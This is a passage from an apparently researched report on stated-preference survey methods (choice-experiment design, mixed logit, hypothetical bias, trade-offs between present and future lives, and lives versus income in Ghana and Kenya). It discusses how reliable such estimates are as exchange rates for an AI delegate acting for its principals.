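| Estimated archive coefficient | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Estimated cost coefficient | −0.02 | −0.04 |
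| Chance of choosing the $30 wetland over the $5 archive | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| WTP for the wetland | $40 | $40 |
| WTP for the archive | $10 | $10 |
| Exchange rate | 4 | 4 |

Noise in a person's answers shrinks all their estimated coefficients by the same factor, so it cancels out of the ratios between them. If two households make the same trade-offs but the second answers more consistently, its coefficients could be twice as large. Comparing the coefficients directly would then wrongly suggest that the second household cares twice as much about wetlands. A delegate that added up coefficients across its principals would make the same mistake and give extra influence to whoever answers most consistently. Some models let both noise and tastes differ between people, but Lancsar and colleagues warn that the two are hard to tell apart in practice.

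### Designing the packages

Researchers first have to decide which features matter. *Stated preferences in the Iranian health system* (Sabin, Hajizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 choice experiments and similar studies, of which 25 drew on earlier literature for this decision, 24 on expert advice, and only four on focus groups. Researchers can easily miss a feature that respondents care about, and respondents may then guess at it. If the survey does not mention flooding, for example, some people will assume that a wetland prevents it. The wetland coefficient then includes the value they place on flood protection, and a delegate that also credits flood protection separately will count it twice.

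The number of possible packages grows quickly with the number of features. *Public preferences for preventative dental care*, a choice experiment in China, had six features with three or four levels each, which makes 1,728 possible packages and almost 1.5 million pairs. The researchers used software to pick 24 choice sets and split them into two blocks, so each person answered 12.

Researchers select the sets by statistical criteria. In an orthogonal design, the features vary independently. If every package with a wetland also cost $50, no analysis could separate people's liking for the wetland from their dislike of the cost. An efficient design relaxes this independence to get more precise coefficients from fewer answers. It may rely on a guess at the coefficients, made before anyone has answered. Jiang, Street and colleagues (2025) point out in *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent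 Engagement?* that a bad guess can make the design much worse.

The levels also have to be far enough apart. The invented household is indifferent between the wetland and the archive when the wetland costs $30 more. If the costs in the survey never differed by more than $20, the household would nearly always prefer the wetland, and the researchers would have to guess the cost difference at which its preference switches. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* explains that the best estimates come from levels that move people back and forth across the point of indifference, but that respondents also have to find the levels realistic.

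Most real decisions include the option of doing nothing. With a free "neither" option that has a V of zero, the household would choose the wetland 37% of the time, the archive 33% and neither 30%. Without that option, respondents must pick a programme even when they want none of them, so a delegate learns which programme they prefer but not whether they want any. Only two of the 30 studies in the review by Sabin and colleagues offered an opt-out.

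### When people have different rates

The simplest logit model gives everyone the same coefficients, so it can produce an average rate that no household holds. Suppose half of the households have a wetland coefficient of 1.4 and the other half 0.2, while all of them have an archive coefficient of 0.2. The true rates are seven and one, but the average coefficients, 0.8 and 0.2, again give a rate of four.

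The simple model also makes implausible predictions about new options. If a second, identical wetland were added to the three options above, the model would predict that the wetlands' combined share rises from 37% to 54%, with the shares for the archive and "neither" shrinking proportionally. In reality, the two wetlands would mostly compete for the same supporters.

Researchers have two main remedies. A latent-class model assumes there are a few types of people and estimates each type's coefficients and size. In this example it would ideally find the sevens and the ones. A mixed logit model lets coefficients vary continuously across people, usually along a bell curve, and estimates the curve's mean and spread. When Lancsar and colleagues let only the general appeal of taking a drug vary in this way, the model fitted the choices far better. The spread was large, with one standard deviation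 in people's attitude to treatment mattering as much as four percentage points of stroke risk.

Mixed logit can leave the average exchange rate across a group without a finite value. If the archive coefficient follows a bell curve, some of its values are close to zero, and dividing the wetland coefficient by them gives extremely large ratios. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the archive coefficient the same for everyone, but that assumes people differ only in how they value the wetland. The median rate is usually a safer summary. Mixed logit also needs more data than researchers tend to collect, according to Hess and Train (2011), in *Recovery of inter- and intra-personal heterogeneity using mixed logit models*.

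Many researchers still use the simplest model, conditional logit, which in its basic form has a single set of coefficients. In the review by Sabin and colleagues, 60% of the studies used conditional logit and 23% used mixed logit.

### Estimating one person's rate

A delegate that acts for an individual needs that individual's rate. A dozen choices are too few to estimate several coefficients from scratch, so researchers start from the group's distribution and adjust it in light of what the person chose. The adjustment is Bayes' rule:

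h(β | y) = P(y | β) × g(β) / P(y)

Here g(β) is the share of people in the group with coefficients β, P(y | β) is the probability that someone with those coefficients would make the choices y, and h(β | y) is the updated probability that this person has them.

Before a household answers any questions, it is equally likely to be of the type with a rate of seven or the type with a rate of one, so its expected rate is four. Households with a rate of seven would choose the $30 wetland over the $5 archive 67% of the time, and those with a rate of one would do so 38% of the time. If the household chooses the wetland, the probability that its rate is seven rises to 64%, and its expected rate rises to about 4.8. If it chooses the archive, its expected rate falls to about 3.1.

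Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, tested how quickly this process approaches customers' true coefficients. They simulated customers with known coefficients, two of which varied across customers with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A guess based on the group alone was wrong by 0.8 on average. The average error fell to 0.72 after one choice, about 0.45 after ten, about 0.35 after twenty and 0.25 after fifty.

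Most surveys ask for 8 to 16 choices, so these figures imply an average error of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. For one artificial customer with ten choices, Revelt and Train report a remaining variance of 0.33 for each coefficient, or a standard deviation of 0.57. If the best estimate for both the wetland and the archive were 1, the plausible range for each would be about −0.1 to 2.1. The estimated exchange rate between them would be 1, but the data would put no upper limit on it because the archive could be worth almost nothing. Estimates from real surveys should be less accurate, because the artificial customers behaved exactly as the model assumes and the researchers knew the group's true distribution.

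These estimates can still help predict choices. Revelt and Train applied the method to a survey about electricity suppliers, held back each customer's last choice, and predicted it far more accurately from the individual estimates than from the group's distribution. A delegate can therefore learn a fair amount from a dozen answers about what someone will choose next, at least on a questionnaire, even if those answers don't precisely determine the person's exchange rate.

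The errors are also systematic. With few choices, every estimate stays close to the group's average, so people look more alike than they are. In the simulation, the spread of the estimates after ten choices was only about 82% of the true spread. Sarrias (2020), in *Individual-specific posterior distributions from Mixed Logit models*, criticizes some researchers for treating the narrower range as a sign of more sensible estimates, when it may only reflect a lack of data. This most harms people with unusual values, because a delegate would bargain for them as if they were more typical than they are.

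Researchers can get more information from each person by asking for the worst of three packages as well as the best, which gives a full ranking with little extra effort. The software company Sawtooth advises in *How Many CBC Questions Per Respondent?* (2023) that each person should see every level of every feature at least six times. With two packages per set and four cost levels, that takes at least 12 sets, about the point when people begin to tire.

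### Features that people ignore

Many respondents ignore some of the features, which researchers call attribute non-attendance. Everything so far assumes that they consider all of them. Jiang and colleagues gave 1,432 Australians 21 choices between two states of health, each described by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. They estimated that only 22% to 28% of people took all five features into account, depending on which software had designed the choices. In versions where two of the five features were the same in both options, which made the comparison easier, the estimate rose to between 28% and 54%.

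This goes against a common design rule. *Preoperative information needs and preferences of refractive surgery patients*, for example, lists minimal overlap among the principles of an optimal design, because a choice between two options with the same feature reveals nothing about that feature's value. The Australian results suggest that this statistical loss can be worth accepting. But in three of the four comparisons, a larger share of people seemed to ignore everything and choose at random with overlap than without it.

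The effect on an exchange rate depends on which feature people ignore. If half of the respondents overlook the cost, the average cost coefficient falls by roughly half, and the estimates become $80 for the wetland and $20 for the archive, but the rate between them is still four. If half overlook the archive instead, the rate doubles to about eight. *Attribute nonattendance in COVID‐19 vaccine choice*, a Chinese survey, estimated that 73% of respondents ignored the price but only 30% ignored effectiveness. A pattern like that would distort the dollar values much more than the rates between a vaccine's other features.

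The usual check is a latent-class model in which each class ignores a particular combination of features. The model sets the coefficients of ignored features to zero and gives everyone who attends to a feature the same coefficient for it. Assuming a shared coefficient is dubious, because a person who cares only a little about archives can end up in the class that ignores them. In *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia*, estimated non-attendance fell substantially once the model let tastes vary, though it did not disappear. *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018) uses a very flexible model and finds non-attendance for only one feature, waiting time, which about 23% of people ignored. It also cites evidence that restrictive models often produced the higher rates found elsewhere. So the Australian survey's figures for full attention are probably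 too low.

Even a perfect test would not show why someone ignored the archive. The delegate should use a value of zero if the person doesn't care about archives, but zero is wrong if they ignored it to save effort.

### Simple rules and tired respondents

Some people follow a simple rule, such as always taking the cheapest option, instead of weighing up the features. In the Chinese vaccine survey, about 5% of respondents seemed to look only at the price. Researchers can try to discourage this by reminding respondents to pay attention. *Would a simple attention-reminder in discrete choice experiments affect heuristics, preferences* tested such a reminder in a survey about livestock markets. In one model, the share of respondents who took every feature into account rose from 6% before the reminder to 18% after it, but in another model the share was below 1% both times. If a short reminder can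 change how people choose, it is hard to treat their earlier answers as settled values.

Some respondents follow a cruder rule and tick the same position every time. In *Does fare communication format matter?* (2026), an experiment on public transport fares, 11.3% of respondents chose the same option in all eight tasks. The standard check is to remove such respondents and estimate the model again, which hardly changed the main results in this experiment. In *Gender, caste, and heterogeneous farmer preferences for wheat varietal traits*, a survey of Indian wheat farmers, only 5% ignored everything except the cost, but removing them markedly changed the estimated willingness to pay for every trait.

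Fatigue makes these habits more likely. MARBEFES's *Guidelines for the application of Stated Preference methods* cite 2011 work by Riccardo Scarpa and colleagues, who found that answers became more informative over the first 9 to 11 sets, as people learned the task, and then deteriorated quite quickly. Most researchers stay near that limit. Sabin and colleagues found an average of 11 sets per person, and a 2025 review, *Preferences of women for maternal healthcare services in low-income and middle-income countries*, found an average of 10. The Australian health survey used 21, about twice as many, which may be another reason so few people seemed to consider everything.

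To detect inattention, researchers often repeat a set later in the survey. In the study of refractive surgery patients, the second and ninth sets were identical, and the researchers excluded anyone who answered them differently. This can exclude careful people. A household that chooses the wetland 52.5% of the time, as in the example, would give the same answer twice only about half the time. The Chinese dental survey used a better test, a set in which one option was superior on every feature, which hardly anyone paying attention should get wrong.

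### The range of levels on offer

Respondents may also judge a level by its place in the range they have seen. A cost of $50 looks steep when the other costs are $5 and $20, and moderate when they go up to $200. *Patients' preferences for primary health care* warns that a choice experiment with waits of zero, one and two days would probably give different results from one with waits of one, three and five days.

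In the extreme case, people respond only to where an amount falls in its range. Doubling all the costs would then halve the cost coefficient and double every willingness to pay, but wouldn't change the exchange rate between wetlands and archives. Doubling the range of wetland sizes would be worse, because it would halve the apparent value of each hectare both in money and relative to archives. The number of levels may matter too, as *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products* cites research suggesting that a feature seems more important when it has more levels than the others.

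The natural check is a split-sample test that gives two groups different ranges. *Population preferences for non-pharmaceutical interventions to control the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* used this design, although its purpose was to test sensitivity to the size of a risk. The highest risk of infection was 25% in one version and 35% in the other, and the top levels of three other features also differed. If people value each percentage point consistently, the two versions should produce similar coefficients per point. A difference could also mean that people care less about each extra point as the risk grows, so researchers should compare the groups over the levels that both saw.

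### Losses that nothing makes up

Because the model adds up the features, it assumes that enough of one can always make up for the loss of another. Sabin and colleagues list this assumption among the method's inherent difficulties. Someone who would not give up the last wetland for any number of archives has no exchange rate between the two, but the model still estimates one. If one household in ten felt this way, the group's estimated rate would rise somewhat, but readers could not tell from the rate alone that some households had refused to trade.

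The Australian survey gives some idea of how many people choose as if nothing could compensate them. In the versions without overlap, between 22% and 45% of respondents fell into classes that chose by a single feature of health, so no improvement in the other four could have changed their choice. In the versions with overlap, Jiang and colleagues found no such class in three of the four designs, and in the fourth they found one containing about 8% of respondents.

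A person who puts mobility above everything else would still look at pain whenever mobility was the same in both options, which happens more often with overlap. They would then appear to use both features without ever accepting less of one for more of the other. The result therefore doesn't show that most of these people had been taking a shortcut and were willing to trade after all.

Researchers can look for respondents who always choose the option that is best on one feature, and ask them why. The choices alone rarely show whether these respondents would refuse any trade, because a survey offers only so much compensation. If no package included more than six archives, a household that would trade its wetland only for twenty or more would give the same answers as a household that would never trade it. A delegate offered thirty archives should accept for the first household and refuse for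 the second.

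## Surveys that trade lives and other moral goods against each other

Most of the surveys described so far value things in money or estimate exchange rates from choices between packages. Some researchers instead ask directly how much of one moral good is worth a given amount of another, such as how many lives saved 25 years from now equal one life saved today. Groups with different values would need rates like these to bargain. But hardly any respondent will ever face such a decision, so researchers can rarely check the answers against behaviour.

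### Counting people instead of dollars

Health economists use a method called the person trade-off. A typical question is "How many people would have to be cured of condition B to do as much good as curing 10 people of condition A?" If the answer is 20, the respondent values one cure of A as much as two cures of B. The method is attractive because governments and charities face similar choices about how many people to help and in what way.

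The more established methods ask about one person's health. Respondents might rate a condition on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health), or say how many healthy years would be as good as ten years with the condition. If someone rates a condition at 0.5, curing it adds half as much as saving a life, so curing 100 people should be as good as saving 50. But the same person might rather save 25 lives than cure 100 people, which means they value a saved life at more than four cures, although their rating implies two.

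In *Individual Utilities Are Inconsistent with Rationing Choices*, Ubel, Loewenstein and colleagues (1996) gave economics students two surveys. In the first, the students rated how much they valued three states of health. In the second, they chose which patients to treat, some of whom had fatal appendicitis. The students soundly rejected the choices that their answers to the first survey implied.

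Both sets of answers could be sincere. When people rate a condition, they think about what it would be like to have it, but when they ration treatment, they may also think that the sickest should come first. A delegate that buys health care for one household and a delegate that divides a public budget might therefore need different exchange rates from the same respondent.

Ubel and colleagues did not recommend replacing ratings with person trade-offs, because the trade-off answers were not consistent enough with one another. The basic test of consistency is whether the ratios multiply correctly. If curing 10 people of condition A is as good as curing 20 of B, and curing 10 of B is as good as curing 30 of C, then curing 10 of A should be as good as curing 60 of C. When researchers ask people to compare A and C directly, the answers do not reliably match the ratio implied by the other two comparisons.

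It might seem that people fail the test because they care less about each additional patient. But this alone need not cause a failure. Suppose the value of curing n people of condition i is vᵢ × nᵃ, where a is less than one. Two programmes are then equally good when

n_B / n_A = (v_A / v_B)^(1/a)

Multiplying this ratio by the ratio for B and C cancels v_B and leaves the ratio for A and C. So people whose concern tapers off in this way would still pass.

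Inconsistent rates are dangerous for a delegate. Suppose its principals say in the direct comparison that 30 cures of C equal 10 cures of A. A delegate acting on all three answers could give up 10 cures of A for 30 of C, then exchange those for 10 cures of B. By the first answer, 10 cures of B are worth only five of A, so the delegate has lost half of the original value through two trades its principals judged fair.

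### Lives saved now and lives saved later

The best-known estimates of how people trade present lives against future ones come from Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*. They surveyed about 3,000 American households by telephone in 1990 and 1991, in Maryland, the Washington area and the country as a whole. In one version, interviewers said that pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 people 25 years from now. Respondents chose between two equally expensive programmes, one that would save the 100 and one that would save the 200, because the government could afford only one. A follow-up question then made the rejected programme more attractive by changing the number of future lives or, in the Washington survey, the delay.

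If a respondent values a life saved T years from now at a fraction z of a life saved today, they should choose 100 lives now over Y lives later whenever z is less than 100 / Y. Cropper and colleagues used the choices to estimate how z varied across respondents, then converted it into a discount rate δ, the rate per year at which the value of a saved life shrinks with delay:

z = exp(−δT)

| Years until the later lives are saved | Later lives equal to one life today (median) | Implied discount rate per year |
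|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 44 | 3.8% |

The implied rate falls steeply as the delay grows, so no single yearly rate describes these answers. If a delegate applied the five-year rate of 16.8% over a century, it would treat one life today as worth about 20 million lives in 100 years instead of 44.

A falling rate also means that people's instructions can stop matching what they want as time passes. Someone who holds all of these median rates would choose today to save 500 people in 100 years over 100 people in 50 years. If they were asked again in 50 years and still held the same rates, they would choose the 100, because those people would then be saved immediately. A delegate that had signed a binding agreement to save the 500 would have to keep it even though its principal no longer wanted it.

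Respondents also disagreed deeply, which the medians don't show. 47% of respondents preferred saving 100 people today to saving 7,000 people 100 years from now. At every delay, about 10% preferred saving fewer people in the future to saving more people now. Of those asked about a ten-year delay, 12% said they would never choose the later programme, however many lives it saved.

In two of the surveys, interviewers asked people who had always chosen the present why. In the Washington survey, 32% thought one should live day by day, 31% expected technology to save future people anyway, and 15% mentioned that the future is uncertain. The answers about technology are partly forecasts, so a delegate that made its own forecast of medical progress and also applied the survey's discount rate would count the same progress twice.

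Cropper and colleagues kept their questions abstract because, in written pretests that described specific programmes, such as incinerating hazardous waste, people reacted to the incinerator, and the number of lives had little consistent effect on their answers. With the abstract questions, support for the present programme rose as its share of the lives increased. But people who first answered questions about delayed lottery winnings discounted future lives somewhat more heavily than those who answered the questions about lives first.

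### The same question in other forms

In 2003 Shane Frederick published a survey of 401 people that asked about present and future lives in several ways. The discount rates varied widely, and many of the formats revealed no preference for the present generation over future ones. Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues report in *How to measure discount rates?* that he compared seven methods and that discounting was lower with matching than with choice. In a matching question, respondents give the number of future lives that would equal a given number today, while in a choice question, like those of Cropper and colleagues, the researcher supplies both numbers.

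Frederick suspected that asking people to choose between saving 100 lives now and 200 later can lead them to infer that future lives ought to count for less, since the question would otherwise be pointless. He also argued that different formats bring different considerations to mind, such as uncertainty about the future. The median answer, which equated one life today with 44 lives in a century, may therefore depend a good deal on how the question was asked, and a delegate that used it could trade away future lives that its principals value as much as present ones.

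Hardisty and colleagues found a similar gap for money. They asked 516 people online to compare a $300 city rebate now with larger rebates in up to 50 years, then analysed the answers of the 316 who passed an attention check. In their model, an amount A paid after D years is worth A / (1 + kD) today. The median k was 0.74 with matching, which makes $300 today worth the same as $522 in a year. With choices, the median k was 1.59 or 2.55, depending on how the researchers selected the options, which raises the equivalent amount to $777 or $1,065.

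For trade-offs involving money, researchers can look at behaviour to decide which survey format to trust. Hardisty and colleagues found that the choice formats were easier to understand and better at predicting real decisions, such as whether people smoked. But smoking reflects how people treat their own future, so it cannot show whether choice or matching gives the better rate for trading the life of a stranger alive now against the life of one born in 80 years. Few people make any decision that could show this.

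Surveys about hypothetical environmental projects give equally unstable rates. Venmans and Groom (2021) measured how much extra weight people give to places or periods with worse environmental quality, expressed as an elasticity. If the weight on an improvement is proportional to quality^(−elasticity), we can convert the elasticity into an exchange rate. When respondents compared people living at the same time, the mean elasticity was 2.9, so an improvement for a group with half the environmental quality would count about 7.5 times as much. When respondents compared the present with a future that had better quality, the elasticity was 1.4, and the same improvement would count 2.6 times as much.

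Other surveys ask whether people care about future generations without asking what they would give up for them. In *How Much Do We Value Future Generations?*, Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues found that most people in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China said they cared. In a study that researchers described in the Miami Herald, Americans on average had at least some moral concern for people up to about 28 generations, or roughly 700 years, in the future. They guessed that other people's concern ended about 175 years sooner. Neither result gives an exchange rate between present and future lives, because someone can care about a person in the year 2700 and still value that person's life at a thousandth of a life today.

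Some designs can use real stakes. In *Positive Time Preference and Intergenerational Equity*, a registered experiment led from Stanford and Harvard, respondents allocate resources over time to people in different age cohorts, and their answers carry incentives. Its listed end date is 2044. An experiment like this could test how people divide money between generations, but nobody could run the equivalent with lives.

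### Younger and older lives

Cropper and colleagues also asked people to choose between curing diseases that kill people aged 20 or 40 and diseases that kill 60-year-olds. The median respondent treated one younger person as equal to about seven 60-year-olds. Years of life saved cannot explain this, because 40% of respondents chose to save 200 people aged 40 (adding about 7,600 years of life) over 6,000 people aged 60 (adding about 120,000). Older respondents were no less inclined than younger ones to favour the young.

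The figure of seven is imprecise because support for the younger group falls slowly as the older group grows. When the choice was between 200 people aged 20 and 1,000 aged 60, 56% chose the younger group. With 2,000 older people, 48% did, and with 6,000, 40% still did. Support crosses 50% somewhere between five and ten older people for each younger one, and a small shift in opinion would move the median considerably.

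Edmond Awad and colleagues ran a much larger choice experiment, with similar questions, on a website open to anyone. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018) reports about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw a self-driving car that could not avoid a fatal accident and chose which of two groups it should spare. The groups differed in size, age, sex, social status and other features, and some included pets. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian countries, so a delegate could not assume that two communities trade lives against each other at the same rate.

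The visitors chose to take part, and many were young, college-educated men, so even 40 million decisions do not represent the views of the world's population. The main results also only compare how often visitors spared each kind of character. They show that visitors favoured the young, but they do not show how many older people visitors would give up for one child.

In 2020, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray raised the more basic objection that the website made visitors choose between, for example, a man and a woman, and gave them no way to ask for equal treatment. When Bigman and Gray added that option to their surveys, most people took it. A forced choice can make people with a slight leaning, or none, appear to have a preference, as in choice experiments with no "neither" option. A delegate that acted on this apparent preference would discriminate in ways that its principals reject.

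### Lives and income in Ghana and Kenya

One survey of this kind helped direct real money. GiveWell, a non-profit that recommends charities, has to compare programmes that save lives with ones that raise incomes. According to its *Research on Moral Weights* (2019), very few researchers had asked people in low-income countries how they would make such trade-offs. GiveWell therefore funded the research organisation IDinsight, which surveyed 1,820 poor people in four regions of Ghana and Kenya in 2019 (Redfern, Li and colleagues, *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods*, 2024).

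The researchers used two methods with the same people. In the first, interviewers described a new disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and asked what respondents would pay for a medicine or vaccine that cut the toll by 5 or by 10. Respondents could spread the payment over the ten years. Dividing the payment by the reduction in risk gives the value of a statistical life:

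$393 / 0.005 = about $78,600

All of these amounts are adjusted for local prices. The payment is large for people who consume about $750 a year, and the result is several times the roughly $14,000 that researchers would get by scaling down American values with the income adjustment they usually prefer. A delegate for poor households could therefore badly misjudge their trade-off rates if it inferred them from those of rich households. The $78,600 figure comes only from the 63% of respondents who passed a set of questions about small probabilities.

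In the second method, respondents took the role of a decision-maker for their community. They first chose between programmes that saved different numbers of people in different age groups, then between programmes that saved five or six young children and gave cash to varying numbers of poor households. These choices were easier to understand, and more than 80% of respondents passed the checks for each set. In a logit model fitted to the answers, one young child's life was worth about 91 cash transfers of $1,000 each, before the price adjustment.

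Redfern and colleagues then compared the two methods:

| Whose life | Value from payments for lower risk | Value from choices between programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Child under 5 | $93,029 | $228,755 |
| Child aged 5–18 | $76,562 | $180,716 |
| Adult under 40 | $83,715 | $25,163 |
| Adult 40 and over | $71,744 | −$162,416 |

The two methods also produce different exchange rates. One child under five is worth 1.1 adults under 40 by the first method and 9.1 by the second.

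Nobody in the researchers' interviews argued that saving older people was bad. The negative value arose because many respondents always saved the younger group, regardless of the numbers in each group. The model assumes that every additional life counts equally and that everyone has the same preferences. It could fit these choices only by giving older lives a value below zero. Redfern and colleagues do not take that value literally, but they believe that the strong preference for the young is real and that the payment questions missed it. This is plausible because respondents gave clear moral reasons for the preference, such as protecting the weakest. However, the size of the 9.1 rate is not very reliable, because it comes from the same model as the negative value.

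The comparison with cash had a similar problem. If respondents kept choosing to save more lives, the researchers raised the number of cash transfers to 1,000 and then to 10,000, but 38% of respondents (52% in Ghana and 24% in Kenya) never switched to the cash. For these people, the survey gives a minimum value of a life but no maximum. The estimates of about 201 transfers per life in Ghana and 15 in Kenya have margins of error so wide that we can learn almost nothing from them about how Ghanaians and Kenyans differ.

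In interviews, some of the people who never switched doubted that the cash would reach the right households or that people would use it well, much as some respondents in the Exxon Valdez survey doubted that the escort ships would work. They were rejecting the programme as they imagined it, and may have been willing to trade lives against income in principle. A delegate with a reliable way to raise incomes would therefore be wrong to treat their answers as a refusal to make that trade.

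IDinsight's *Using people's preferences and values to inform funding decisions* reports that respondents put more weight on saving lives relative to cash than GiveWell had assumed, and more on young children relative to everyone else. The results helped to update GiveWell's 2019 model. The survey could not establish how much each of its two methods should count, so the researchers let GiveWell's staff decide how to weight the two methods and earlier studies. The rates used to guide funding therefore reflected both respondents' answers and staff judgment.

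## Comparisons of stated payments with real payments and with later answers

For goods that can be sold, such as art prints and hunting permits, researchers can compare what people say they would pay with what they really pay. Nobody could have tested the Ghanaian and Kenyan answers this way, because it would have meant making people choose between real lives and real cash. Economists call the difference between stated and real payments hypothetical bias. People usually overstate what they would pay, and estimates of the average overstatement range from about a fifth to a factor of three. An exchange rate would still be correct if people exaggerated by the same factor about everything, but there is much less evidence on whether they do.

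### Selling the good for real

In a typical laboratory test, one group says what it would pay for an art print and another group bids for it with real money. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) describes two common ways to give people a reason to bid what the item is worth to them. In a Vickrey auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. In a Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery, participants state the most they would pay, the researchers draw a price at random, and anyone who stated at least that price has to buy at it. Someone who values the print at $10 may end up paying $13 if they say $15, or miss the chance to buy it for $8 if they say $6.

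Researchers can also put both questions to the same people, which shows how much each person exaggerates. Schmidt and Bijmolt found larger gaps with this design than when different people answered each question. We might expect the opposite, because people who stick to the figure they gave first would hide some of the bias.

Real payments are an imperfect standard for judging survey answers. Loomis (2014) explains in *Strategies for Overcoming Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Surveys* that people may bid no more than the shop price of a similar good, however much they value it. Survey answers can also understate value. In one comparison, hunters' answers valued deer and elk licences at about half the amount researchers calculated from licence sales at different prices. The hunters may have worried that high answers would raise the fee.

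The tests most relevant to wetlands and archives compare a survey with a binding vote. Robert Johnston surveyed a small New England community about a water supply project four months before residents voted on it, and found no significant difference between the share of yes votes in the survey and in the referendum. Christian Vossler and Sharon Watson surveyed a Massachusetts community about a property tax to pay for open space and historic preservation. In the survey, 50.7% voted yes, compared with 53.5% in the referendum.

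These results are impressive, but a referendum tests only one price. A survey can match the vote at that price and still greatly exaggerate how many people would pay twice as much, which would inflate its estimate of the average value. The Massachusetts vote also covered open space and historic preservation together, so it could not show how residents would trade one for the other.

Pure existence values are the hardest to test against real payments, because researchers would have to provide the good and then collect money even from people who hoped to free-ride. Loomis notes that researchers often use donations as the real payment instead. Patricia Champ and colleagues did this for a project to remove roads on the north rim of the Grand Canyon. As we saw, people have reasons to overstate a hypothetical donation and, when they actually donate, to give less than the good is worth to them,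 so hypothetical and real donations can differ widely even if nobody misjudges their own values.

### The size of the overstatement

The estimate of three comes from John List and Craig Gallet's 2001 review of 29 studies. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2003) reported a median ratio of stated to real payments of only 1.35. Two more recent reviews, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2019) and *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* (Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues, 2019), covered many more comparisons.

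| Review | What it covered | Stated value divided by real value |
|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 studies of WTP and WTA | About 3 |
| Murphy and colleagues | 83 comparisons from 28 studies, WTP only | Mean 2.60, median 1.35 |
| Atozou and colleagues | 462 comparisons from 87 studies, WTP only | Mean 2.11, median 1.41 |
| Kanya and colleagues | 159 comparisons from 50 papers, direct questions only | Simple average 3.2, weighted average 1.79 |
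| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 115 estimates from 77 studies of consumer goods | Average 1.21 |

These figures are more consistent than they seem. A few very large ratios raise the means. If nine goods had a ratio of 1.35 and a tenth had a ratio of 14, the mean would be about 2.6. Murphy and colleagues describe List and Gallet's result as an average and consider their own mean consistent with it. Loomis calls the same result a median and attributes most of the difference to List and Gallet's inclusion of willingness to accept (WTA).

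The WTA comparisons certainly affected the average. When Murphy and colleagues went back to the original studies, they found only eight comparisons of stated and real WTA. Two of these, from a single study, had ratios of 28.2 and 25.8, which add almost a whole point to a simple average of 55 comparisons. That study used an open-ended question for the stated values and an auction for the real ones, so part of the gap may be due to the change of method. Once Murphy and colleagues removed the pair, the difference between the bias in WTP and in WTA was no longer statistically significant. They did not conclude that the two are equally biased, because there were too few WTA studies to tell. A delegate that has to give things up therefore has little evidence of how far its principals' stated WTA is from what they would really accept.

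The estimated bias also depends on how the comparisons are weighted. Kanya and colleagues found a simple average ratio of stated to real payments of 3.2, but it fell to 1.79 when they gave more weight to precise comparisons and left out those without the necessary statistics. They analysed yes/no results separately and found an odds ratio of 2.37, which isn't comparable with a ratio of dollars. If 40% of people really buy something, an odds ratio of 2.37 means that about 61% say they would. They also found that the hypothetical and real surveys often differed in ways other than the payment, so some of the measured bias may come from those differences.

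Researchers have had little success explaining when the bias is large. List and Gallet found less of it for private goods, which people can buy for themselves, than for public goods. Atozou and colleagues compared earlier reviews and report that Murphy and colleagues found the same, Joseph Little and Robert Berrens found no significant difference, and Foster and Burrows found more bias for private goods. The largest review, Penn and Hu's *Understanding hypothetical bias* (2018), covered 131 studies and found more bias for public goods. In the data that Atozou and colleagues collected, the medians are almost identical, at 1.41 for private goods and 1.39 for public goods.

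Part of the trouble is that researchers have no accepted theory for choosing which features of a study to examine, and those features tend to occur together. For instance, in the studies that Murphy and colleagues reviewed, students usually answered in group settings such as classrooms, so it is hard to say whether the students or the setting caused any extra bias.

### What overstatement does to an exchange rate

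If people overstate one good by a factor f₁ and another by f₂, the rate they would really accept is

real rate = stated rate × f₂ / f₁

The household's stated rate of four archives to one wetland is correct if it overstates both payments by the same factor, whether 1.35 or 3. If, for illustration, it overstates the wetland by a factor of 3 and the archive by 1.35, it would really pay $13.33 for the wetland instead of $40, and $7.41 for the archive instead of $10. One wetland is then worth 1.8 archives. If the factors are swapped, one wetland is worth about nine archives.

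Exaggeration may also add a fixed amount to each answer instead of multiplying it, which can distort the rate even when the amount is the same for both. If the household adds $5 to both answers because it likes to appear generous, its real values are $35 and $5, and the real rate is seven. A delegate that relied on the stated rate of four would then accept too few archives for a wetland.

Some evidence suggests that the factors differ. Schmidt and Bijmolt found more overstatement for expensive products than for cheap ones. They had predicted this because a tight budget limits what people really spend but not what they say they would spend. They also found more overstatement for specialty goods, which people search for and compare carefully before buying, than for other products. If the first pattern held for public programmes, people would overstate what they would pay for the $40 wetland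 by a larger factor than for the $10 archive, and the real rate would be below four. But we don't know whether it holds, since their study covered only consumer goods.

The pattern may differ for sellers. In *From Hypothetical to Real (2025)*, a study of pawn-shop deals, sellers' hypothetical prices were further from their real ones for personal possessions than for things they had bought or found. The gaps were smaller for high-value goods. Some of this could be haggling, because sellers have an obvious reason to start high. Still, a delegate could face the same problem if its principals overstated the compensation they would need for a cherished local wetland but answered accurately about an archive they had only read about.

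Some stated values are too low, which makes the problem worse. According to a 2019 study by Krčál and colleagues, quoted in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* by Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, most surveys put a substantially lower value on saving travel time than people's real journeys imply. If a survey put an hour of travel time at half its true value and a wetland at twice its true value, the exchange rate between them would be wrong by a factor of four.

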